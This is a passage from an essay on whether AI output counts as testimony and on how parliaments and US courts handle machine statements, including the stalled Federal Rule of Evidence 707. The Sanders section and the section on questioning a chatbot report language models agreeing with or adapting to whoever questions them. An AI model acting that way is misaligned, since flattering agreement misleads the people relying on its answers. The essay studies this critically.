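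Butlin and Viebahn also consider *proxy assertion*, in which a person asserts something by means of an AI system's output. If the campaign for closure publishes the morning speech as its own, it has asserted the speech's content, and it could hardly adopt the afternoon speech as well. Proxy assertion presumably also requires the person's consent, so Congressman Beyer asserted nothing through DonBot, the stand-in that a rival built without his permission.

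### Quasi-testimony and AI-testimony

Other philosophers think theories of testimony should include machines. Freiman and Miller point to airport announcements. A passenger learns the gate number in the same way whether an employee or a computer reads it out, so it seems arbitrary to call only the employee's words an assertion.

The term *quasi-testimony* has been proposed for machine output that meets two conditions. The machine's makers must have designed it to produce output that listeners experience as similar enough to human testimony. The output must also conform to a norm that derives from, or is similar to, the norm for a person's testimony in the same situation. Passengers who hear an automated announcement, for example, can then regard its accuracy as something they are entitled to expect, not only something they predict from past announcements.

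Freiman and Miller considered a stricter test, from the philosophers Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler, under which a machine can assert something only if it can be insincere. Some simple machines pass this test. For example, a call centre's recording may tell a caller that she is third in line because the designers thought this number would keep her from hanging up. An ordinary gate announcement cannot be insincere, but Freiman and Miller saw no good reason to exclude it.

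Freiman and Miller kept the prefix "quasi" because of four differences between machines and people. Machines could not be playful, could not leave their script, and had no moral worth. They also made different kinds of mistakes, such as charging a man $81 billion for a tank of petrol. The first two differences now seem doubtful, since language models make jokes and answer unscripted questions. Freiman and Miller foresaw this and wrote that the notion would then need rethinking. In *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (2026), Weng Hong argues that the notion is already unnecessary and that people should simply accept AI testimony. But the difference in moral worth still stands, and it matters most to those who think testimony requires responsibility.

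The statistics a debating machine cites can count as quasi-testimony if its makers designed it to report facts accurately. The conclusion it argues for is a poor candidate for quasi-testimony, because a person arguing an assigned side has no obligation to believe the conclusion. There is therefore no norm of truthfulness for the machine to imitate when it states one.

Freiman later developed the idea for language models under the name *AI-testimony*, with three conditions:

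1. The output states a proposition, or the listener can infer one from it.
2. An AI system generates the output and software delivers it, with no other person directly involved.
3. The listener experiences it much as she would experience the same statement from a person.

The third condition is a matter of degree, and a talking humanoid robot meets it more fully than a text chat does. The system does not need intentions, and Freiman assigns responsibility to the people and institutions behind it, not to the system. Both of the debater's speeches meet the conditions, as long as no operator chose between drafts.

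By Freiman's formal definition, a person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the proposition is true, even if the system is unreliable. If there is a right answer about the high street and it is closure, then the morning audience has gained knowledge from the machine and the afternoon audience has not, although a coin toss could have decided which speech each heard. On most theories, a lucky guess is not knowledge. Freiman could repair the definition by requiring the system to be reliable on the subject, but a listener would then have to find out how reliable it is, as on Sosa's account.

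Bell's master's thesis at Virginia Tech, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), raises two other objections. First, the condition about human involvement may exclude interesting cases. A student has several language models write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and submits the one she likes best. Her professor realises that a machine wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media from it. Because the student selected the essay, it might not count as AI-testimony. The same would be true of a debate in which an operator broadcasts the best of twenty speeches.

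Bell's other objection is that a new name for machine speech doesn't help anyone decide when to believe it. Freiman can answer that he meant to mark out a subject for study, and he explicitly leaves the distribution of trust and responsibility to future work. That is a fair defence of a definition, but a listener in the town hall still has to decide whether to believe the 8% figure.

### The machine as an instrument

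The philosopher Sanford Goldberg compares machines to thermometers. As Freiman and Miller explain his view, how justified someone is in relying on a thermometer depends only on her own grounds, such as its past accuracy or her reasons for trusting the manufacturer. When she relies on a person, her justification also depends on how well that person formed his opinion. Goldberg later accepted that manufacturers follow norms that entitle users to expect certain things of their products, but he still did not call the readings testimony.

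Freiman and Miller reply that people sometimes work like instruments too. In their example, a constable on patrol wonders how his wife is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman on a balcony, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to the wife. Her reply, "She's fine", comes back through the same people. The paperboy is responsible only for passing on the message correctly. Goldberg might respond that the chain ends with the wife, who is responsible for the message's content, whereas nobody is responsible in that way for the content of a thermometer reading.

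Many of Project Debater's figures could be traced to a journalist, but a language model's may not trace back to anyone. When a language model reports that shop takings rose by 8%, the figure may come from a study, from a garbled mix of several studies, or from no source at all. The listener can't tell which from the sentence alone, but she can ask for the source and look it up.

Making instruments reliable also takes a great deal of work. Early water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists had no perfect thermometer to check them against, so they compared and adjusted the instruments over generations. Even the standard second is a weighted average of several atomic clocks, which need occasional recalibration. Freiman and Miller use this history to argue against Sosa's picture of instruments as simply reliable.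 Anyone who treats language models as instruments would likewise have to test them on questions with known answers, compare them with other sources, and repeat the tests after each update.

On this view, the debater's conclusion is evidence only of which side the operator chose. The statistics it cites can still be informative if someone has tested how often the system gets such figures right when arguing for a side. It might be more accurate when answering neutral questions.

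The comparison with thermometers leaves out the reasons a debater gives, which listeners can assess for themselves. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, offers a way to keep the comparison and still explain why the words matter. He holds that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but that people treat them as meaningful in a kind of make-believe and can gain real knowledge by doing so, much as they do from scientific instruments. The audience can go along with the idea that the machine is "defending" closure, and test its argument, without believing that it holds an opinion.

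### Treating it as if it were a person

Bell suggests that people can often set aside the question of whether machines really testify. He proposes modeling an AI system as a human testifier, roughly as scientists use one system to model another. For example, someone who must choose between two AI systems that disagree about a subject she doesn't know can ask how she would choose between two human experts. She would look at their track records, whether other experts agree with them, and signs of bias. Each of these affects how likely a source is to be right and has a counterpart in AI systems.

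Bell adapts the method's conditions from the philosopher Mary Hesse's work on analogies in science. The two cases must share the features that support the conclusion, and no known difference between them can undermine it. He lists several differences between people and AI systems. People can be sincere, and they can face practical consequences for their mistakes. AI systems can be hacked and depend on their training data.

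The machine in the town hall is like a human debater with an assigned side. Nobody should believe that the street ought to close just because either of them argued for it. The analogy works less well for the statistics they cite. People trust a debater's figures partly because she would be embarrassed to be caught making them up. The machine has no such motive, so people would have to rely on its record of accuracy where they would rely on a human debater's reputation.

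A critic could say that the method is useful only to people who already know which differences matter. Bell concedes that no general argument can show that the analogy will hold for every question. He recommends starting with the analogy and dropping it when a relevant difference is obvious. This has a practical advantage for listeners, who can look into a machine's track record without first deciding whether it has beliefs.

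### Sincerity when somebody else picks the side

In student competitions, a draw often decides who argues which side. A debater assigned to argue for closing a street doesn't assert in her own name that it should close, because everyone present knows why she is arguing for it. When Neil Lawrence spoke at the Cambridge Union in defence of a motion he disagreed with, he was not lying. A barrister likewise argues for her client without vouching for his innocence.

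Debaters and barristers have much less freedom with facts. A debater who invents the 8% figure has lied to her audience, and a barrister who knowingly misleads a court can lose the right to practise. In the same speech, each argues for a conclusion without asserting it and asserts the facts that support it.

Neither a debating machine nor a human debater asserts the conclusion they argue for, so arguing both sides does not set the machine apart. The human does assert the facts cited in support, and answers for them. If Sparrow and Flenady, Almotahari, or Butlin and Viebahn are right, the machine does not assert those facts. Freiman and Miller would allow that it quasi-testifies to them.

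A human debater and a language model also differ after the debate. If the audience asks what each really thinks about the high street, the person's answer is an ordinary assertion, while the model's answer is another output that raises the same doubts as its speeches.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. His example was a machine that only prints out its internal state. Any other output would be a malfunction rather than insincerity, because the machine has no means of being insincere. Language models are less like this machine. Carro and colleagues found that models gave consistent answers to many moral questions but could still argue for the opposite view when assigned to do so. So there can be a stable difference between a model's usual answer and what it says under instruction.

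A model that argues against its usual answer in a debate is insincere only if it believes that answer, which may just be the one that training has favoured. Bell, who assumes that current systems have no mental states, lists sincerity among the human properties without an AI counterpart. A listener can still ask the model the question without assigning it a side, but the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

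Whether the machine can be insincere matters less if the audience knows that somebody assigned its side. If the organisers conceal this, listeners may mistake the speech for honest advice. Nickel argues that designers create insincere speech when they know a machine is supposed to report the truth and deliberately program it not to for some other purpose. Organisers who concealed the assignment would be deceiving the audience even if the machine cannot lie.

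### What listeners can learn from both speeches

If the machine argues that people on foot buy more than people in cars because they pass more shop windows, a listener can check the reasoning against her own town. Even Sparrow and Flenady should not object, since she, not the machine, is then responsible for the conclusion. But she can't work out by reasoning alone what happened to shop sales in the neighbouring town.

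Someone who hears both speeches is better informed than someone who hears one. The afternoon speech includes the 12 closed shops, which the morning speech left out. But both speeches come from the same model, which may make the same mistake or overlook the same study both times, so they are not like two independent witnesses.

She can learn most from admissions. Suppose the machine, arguing against closure in the afternoon, concedes that takings rose. It has less reason to include this point, so it might concede a rise only three times in ten when there was one, and only twice in a hundred when there was none. The fraction in the earlier formula is then 15, and a listener who started with even odds should be about 94% confident that takings rose, compared with 82% when the same statement came from the side it helped. This reasoning fails if a false figure is already in the machine's training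 data, because the machine may then repeat it whichever side it is on.

The equal quality of the speeches is harder to interpret. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, AI debaters won more often when they had the right answer. If this also held for questions about high streets, two equally convincing speeches would suggest that the evidence is fairly balanced. But a skilled debater might make a weak case sound as good as a strong one, and the audience can't easily tell which is the case. Listeners would do better to ask the organisers where each figure came from and who has checked it, because that gives them a person who can answer for the claim.

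## Machine statements before parliaments and courts

Legislatures and courts depend on statements from people whose honesty they can't take for granted, so they have rules about who may speak, how the other side can expose a false statement, and who is responsible for it. Parliaments have mostly improvised when the speaker was a machine. The US federal courts have spent more than three years trying to write a rule for machine statements but have not adopted one.

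### Machines questioned by legislators

Pepper, a humanoid robot based at Middlesex University, appeared before the House of Commons Education Committee in October 2018, during an inquiry into how automation would change education and work. The robot introduced itself, thanked the chair and answered questions about its work and the future role of robots. People had written the answers in advance, so the MPs learned what the university's team wanted to tell them, and a team member could have read out the same words. Pressing the robot on an answer would have been pointless, because it could add nothing to the script.

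The robot Ai-Da had no such script when it appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October 2022. It shut down during the session, and its creator, the art dealer Aidan Meller, had to restart it. The chair ruled that the robot was "not a witness in its own right", treating it much like an exhibit Meller had brought. If the robot had said something false, the committee could have asked Meller to correct it.

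That solution works best when the responsible person is present and knows where the answers came from. Meller could explain how he prepared the robot, but probably not why the language model produced one sentence rather than another. Philosophers who think testimony requires a responsible speaker would say he could vouch only for what he was able to check.

Senator Bernie Sanders questioned Claude in a video of 19 March 2026. Claude took no oath and no other senator asked questions, though the video looked a little like a hearing. Critics objected that Sanders asked leading questions, which suggest the answer the questioner wants. "Why should people worry about how much data AI companies collect?" is a leading question because it assumes they should.

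American courts generally forbid lawyers to ask their own witnesses leading questions but allow such questions for the other side's witnesses. A hostile witness has reasons to resist the lawyer's suggestions, so an admission from one is useful evidence. A chatbot may not resist, since training often makes language models inclined to agree with the user. Claude's milder answers to someone presented as Donald Trump suggest that it adapted to the questioner. Its concessions to Sanders are therefore weak evidence about the industry, although what it said about data collection may still have been true.

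### Safeguards for human witnesses

A witness in court usually swears or solemnly promises to tell the truth. If she lies, the state can prosecute her for perjury. She testifies where the judge and jury can see her, and the opposing lawyer can cross-examine her to test her account.

A language model can recite an oath, but this gives no further reason to believe it, because the model can't be prosecuted for perjury. A court could punish a person who knowingly used the model to mislead, and this may deter some lies. But it won't prevent unintended errors, which probably make up most machine errors.

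Demeanour is no better a guide to whether a statement is true. Even a human witness may seem nervous while telling the truth. Designers choose a robot's face and a chatbot's tone, so a hesitant voice need not mean that the answer is uncertain. The Lords could not judge from Ai-Da's facial expressions whether its statements were true.

Cross-examination is the safeguard that courts value most. They restrict hearsay mainly because the opposing lawyer can't cross-examine a person who isn't there. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. But the federal judges' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the rules of evidence, doubts that the hearsay rule applies to AI. Judge Jesse Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and that nobody can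 cross-examine an AI process. A chatbot can answer questions, but its answers may reveal little about how it produced the original statement.

### Errors that a machine can hide

Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed other ways to test machines in *Machine Testimony* (Yale Law Journal, 2017). Lawyers traditionally worry that a human speaker may lie, misperceive or misremember something, or express herself ambiguously. Roth argued that machines have comparable weaknesses, which she called "black box dangers".

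A machine may be *false by design*. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected an official test, so the results understated how much the cars polluted on the road. The makers, not the cars, intended to deceive. A system that learns from data can also acquire a tendency to give false answers that nobody intended.

Output can also be *inarticulate*, meaning that people are likely to misunderstand it. Suppose accounting software labels a payment "low risk" because it resembles payments that auditors accepted in the past. A juror may take the label to mean that the payment was legitimate, which is a much stronger claim.

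Finally, a machine may be *analytically unsound* because its programmers made a coding error or a bad assumption, or because an operator entered the wrong data. In a New York murder case that Roth discusses, two programs analysed the same DNA evidence, and only one produced a result that implicated the defendant. Reading the outputs carefully would not have shown which analysis was better.

Roth's substitutes for courtroom questioning mostly apply before the trial. Courts could require protocols for designing and operating a machine, and let the opposing party test it with different data and assumptions. They could require disclosure of its earlier outputs, which might contradict the one offered in court. Programmers or other experts could testify about the design. For some machines, courts could also require corroborating evidence or warn juries about particular errors.

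Roth also argued that a machine can be a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Roth wanted defendants to have a meaningful way to challenge machine evidence, which may mean access to the system instead of questions in court. This seems to contradict the Lords' chair, but the chair was addressing a different problem, which was how to make a person responsible for Ai-Da's statements.

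### The gap that Rule 707 would close

Steptoe's *AI In The Courtroom* (2026) gives the example of a fraud trial in which the defence offers a forensic accounting report produced by an AI system trained on millions of financial records. The report concludes that the government's theory doesn't fit the data. A human accountant testifying to the same conclusion would have to satisfy Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which sets the conditions for expert testimony.

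Rule 702 applies to an accountant's use of the AI system if she relies on it in her testimony. It isn't clear that the rule applies if the defence offers the system's report without an expert. According to the National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), such a report usually only has to be relevant and authenticated.

Authentication shows that an item is what the party offering it claims it is. The defence could prove that the report came from the accounting system, but the report could still be wrong. The witness presenting it might also be a layperson. Furman's committee was concerned about people who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and had no idea how it worked.

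The committee therefore proposed a new Rule 707. The version published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness. If Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a human witness, the machine's output would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702(a) to (d) before the court could admit it. The rule exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

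Under those requirements, the party offering the accounting report would have to show that it is more likely than not that:

1. The report will help the jury decide something at issue, such as whether certain payments were fraudulent.
2. The system had enough facts or data. A report that used only the accounts chosen by the defendant might fail here.
3. Its principles and methods are reliable. A system trained on supermarkets' records, for example, may not work for a shipping company.
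4. It applied those methods reliably to this case. A sound program can still give a bad result if somebody enters a payment twice or in the wrong currency.

The proposed Rule 707 would have required the party that wanted to use the report to first persuade the judge that it was reliable. At present, an opponent who suspects that the report is unreliable may have to find the error herself.

Rule 707 would have covered output that everyone agreed came from a machine, not evidence whose origin was in dispute. If one side offered a recording of a politician's voice as genuine and the other called it an AI-generated fake, the dispute would be about authenticity. The committee has a separate draft rule for such deepfakes, Rule 901(c).

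### Objections to the proposal

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline of 16 February 2026. Three supported the published rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

The most common complaint was that "machine-generated" covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation pointed out that the term, taken literally, includes a computer printout (WLF 2026). The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' organisation, argued that the rule could impose stricter standards on location data and surveillance footage that courts now admit routinely, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

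These critics were right about the term, but the proposal also required that the output would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A printed phone bill wouldn't normally meet that condition, but a program's conclusion about who had used the phone might. Roth suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

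That wording would also fit an example discussed at the committee's May 2026 meeting. Police often use Cellebrite software to extract a phone's contents. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that an exact copy of the contents may need no expert to explain it. If an AI tool then analyzes the messages to identify the owner's most important contacts, the result is an inference that an expert would normally have to defend.

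WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that the rule would let in more of the unreliable testimony the committee meant to keep out. By explaining how a party could offer AI output without an expert, the rule might encourage parties to try. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". Her reply is convincing where judges now admit such evidence after checking only its relevance and authenticity. But some lawyers might not have thought of leaving out the expert until a rule described how.

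Tying the test to Rule 702 was also controversial. Testimony for the hearing of 15 January 2026 included the objection that judges would have to adapt terms meant for human experts to models and algorithms (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). A separate standard could deal directly with matters such as training data. The committee's difficulty with this was that an expert may also rely on an AI system. With two standards, the accounting report might have to pass one test when an accountant presented it and another when nobody did.

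Critics also worried that a party with little money might be unable to hire someone who can analyse a complex AI system, while a large company can hire several. This concern is valid, but the present arrangement also disadvantages poorer parties, because they may have to discover the flaws in a wealthy opponent's software.

Opinions differed on whether the problem exists yet. The Department of Justice said that parties offering AI output without an expert remained a problem for the future, and that judges could use their existing powers. Owens said that federal defenders were already seeing such evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed with her that the time for a rule had come, but the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers asked the committee to pause because the technology was changing so quickly (NACDL, 2026).

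### What the committee decided

Furman's committee met on 7 May 2026 and considered three revisions. The first required an expert to establish the AI system's reliability before the evidence could go to the jury. The second normally required this but let a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The third also required an expert at the trial, so that somebody could be cross-examined.

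Members preferred the second version. It replaced "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence" and dropped the exception for simple instruments. It also required parties to give notice that they intended to use AI output, and exempted facts so well established that a court can accept them without proof. The committee's reporter gave the example of distances from Google Maps.

The draft took its definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which describes machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. This definition could arguably cover a spam filter or a route planner, so it doesn't fully solve the problem of breadth.

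In the draft's explanatory note, the committee tells judges to ask whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the opposing party can get access to it. Roth had recommended something similar nine years earlier.

The committee also tried to address systems that nobody can explain. Judge Richard Sullivan had raised this problem in 2024, observing in Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* that the lack of a witness who can explain a system "doesn't mean it's not reliable", but does make the usual tests difficult to apply. Under the revised draft, a judge should usually exclude the output of an unexplainable process. The party offering it could overcome this with validation studies that show a low error rate and an expert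 who describes the system's training. This exception seems sensible, since a system can have a good record even if nobody knows why it works.

A party that had an expert's help before the trial might still present the output to the jury without one. Furman acknowledges that jurors would then have less help judging how much weight to give it. The draft note suggests that judges tell juries not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it. Such an instruction may have limited effect if jurors trust machines as readily as Noam Slonim thought Project Debater's audiences did.

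Because the changes were substantial, the committee would have had to publish the revised rule for another round of comments. It decided to consult technical experts and litigators first. In its report for the 3 and 4 June meeting of the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, it listed Rule 707 as a matter for information and did not ask for approval. Furman's committee had already decided in May to keep working on the rule, although some accounts say the Standing Committee sent it back in June.

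The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software. Representatives of OpenAI and Meta said deepfakes were becoming harder to detect. But only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed by the courts' research centre had encountered a deepfake challenge.

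The meeting did not settle the future of either rule. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Until a new rule takes effect, judges have to decide under the existing rules how much proof of reliability to demand.

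### Questioning a chatbot and testing the system

Suppose the accounting system in the fraud trial has a chat window, and the judge lets the prosecutor question it. The prosecutor could ask which accounts it used and find out that it had left out a subsidiary. She could ask for the source of a figure and look it up. If two of the system's answers contradicted each other, the jury would know that at least one was wrong.

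An answer that changed would be harder to interpret. A prosecutor might insist that a payment was suspicious until the system agreed with her. A human accountant who changes her answer under cross-examination often does so because she knows of a fact that she can't explain away, but the system may have changed its answer because its training rewarded agreement. Asking the system why it did so produces more text, which may not describe the process that led to the change.

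Testing the system avoids some of this uncertainty. The prosecutor's expert could run the defence's original instructions fifty times and see how often the system reached the same conclusion. She could then change one detail at a time, such as the client's name or a hint about the desired result. The people who compared Claude's answers to "Sanders" and "Trump" did this on a small scale, and learned something that Sanders could not have learned by asking Claude whether it was biased.

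The expert could also test the system on payments whose status is already known. Suppose she uses 1,000 honest payments and 1,000 fraudulent ones, and the system labels 990 of the honest ones "ordinary". The label's value as evidence depends on how many fraudulent payments also receive it. The table shows two possible results and, for each, how confident a juror who started with even odds should be that a payment is honest after learning that the system labelled it "ordinary".

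| Fraudulent payments labelled "ordinary" | How much more often honest payments get the label | Confidence that the payment is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | 19.8 times | 95% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 1.65 times | 62% |

In both cases, the system correctly identifies 99% of honest payments. A defence lawyer could quote that figure truthfully even if the system missed most frauds. Even lengthy questioning of the system would not reliably reveal how many frauds it misses, because it may have no information about its own error rate.

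Tests have limits too. If the system makes no mistakes on 100 test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, since a system with that error rate would make no mistakes on 100 cases about one time in twenty. The test cases also have to resemble the case in court, because a system may recognise invented invoices but miss a fraud that uses real invoices with inflated prices. The expert needs to test the version of the software that produced the report, since the vendor may have updated it.

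She also needs access, which vendors may refuse. The National Law Review notes that developers of forensic tools are reluctant to reveal methods that took them years to develop. Under the revised Rule 707, a party that chose a secret system might be unable to prove that the system was reliable. A court could sometimes protect the vendor by letting an expert test the system without making the code public, although some errors are much easier to find in the code itself.

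The other side needs the prompts, meaning the instructions a user typed, to see what the party asked the system to do, because neither a conversation nor a set of tests shows this. In litigation over a fatal explosion in Houston, an engineer whom 3M had hired as an expert handed over about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history during his deposition, a session of sworn questioning before trial. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that one of his requests was to "show how 3M is 0% at fault".

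That request shows that the engineer had asked for a particular conclusion, which a reader of the finished report couldn't have known. It doesn't prove that his conclusions were wrong. Even in a federal court, Rule 707 wouldn't have applied, because a human expert testified. His presence made the records more useful, since the opposing lawyers could ask him under oath why he had written the prompts and how much of the report was his own.

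Courts haven't settled when parties must disclose records of AI use. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal magistrate judge ordered the foundation to produce its expert's prompts, reasoning that an expert's method is open to investigation. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. In Ontario, the committee responsible for civil court rules has proposed requiring parties to identify the AI system and disclose its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

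Complete records would also show whether a party had generated twenty reports and submitted the most favourable one. The prosecutor's expert could similarly run many tests and mention only the failures, but she would be testifying under oath, and the defence could ask how many tests she had run.
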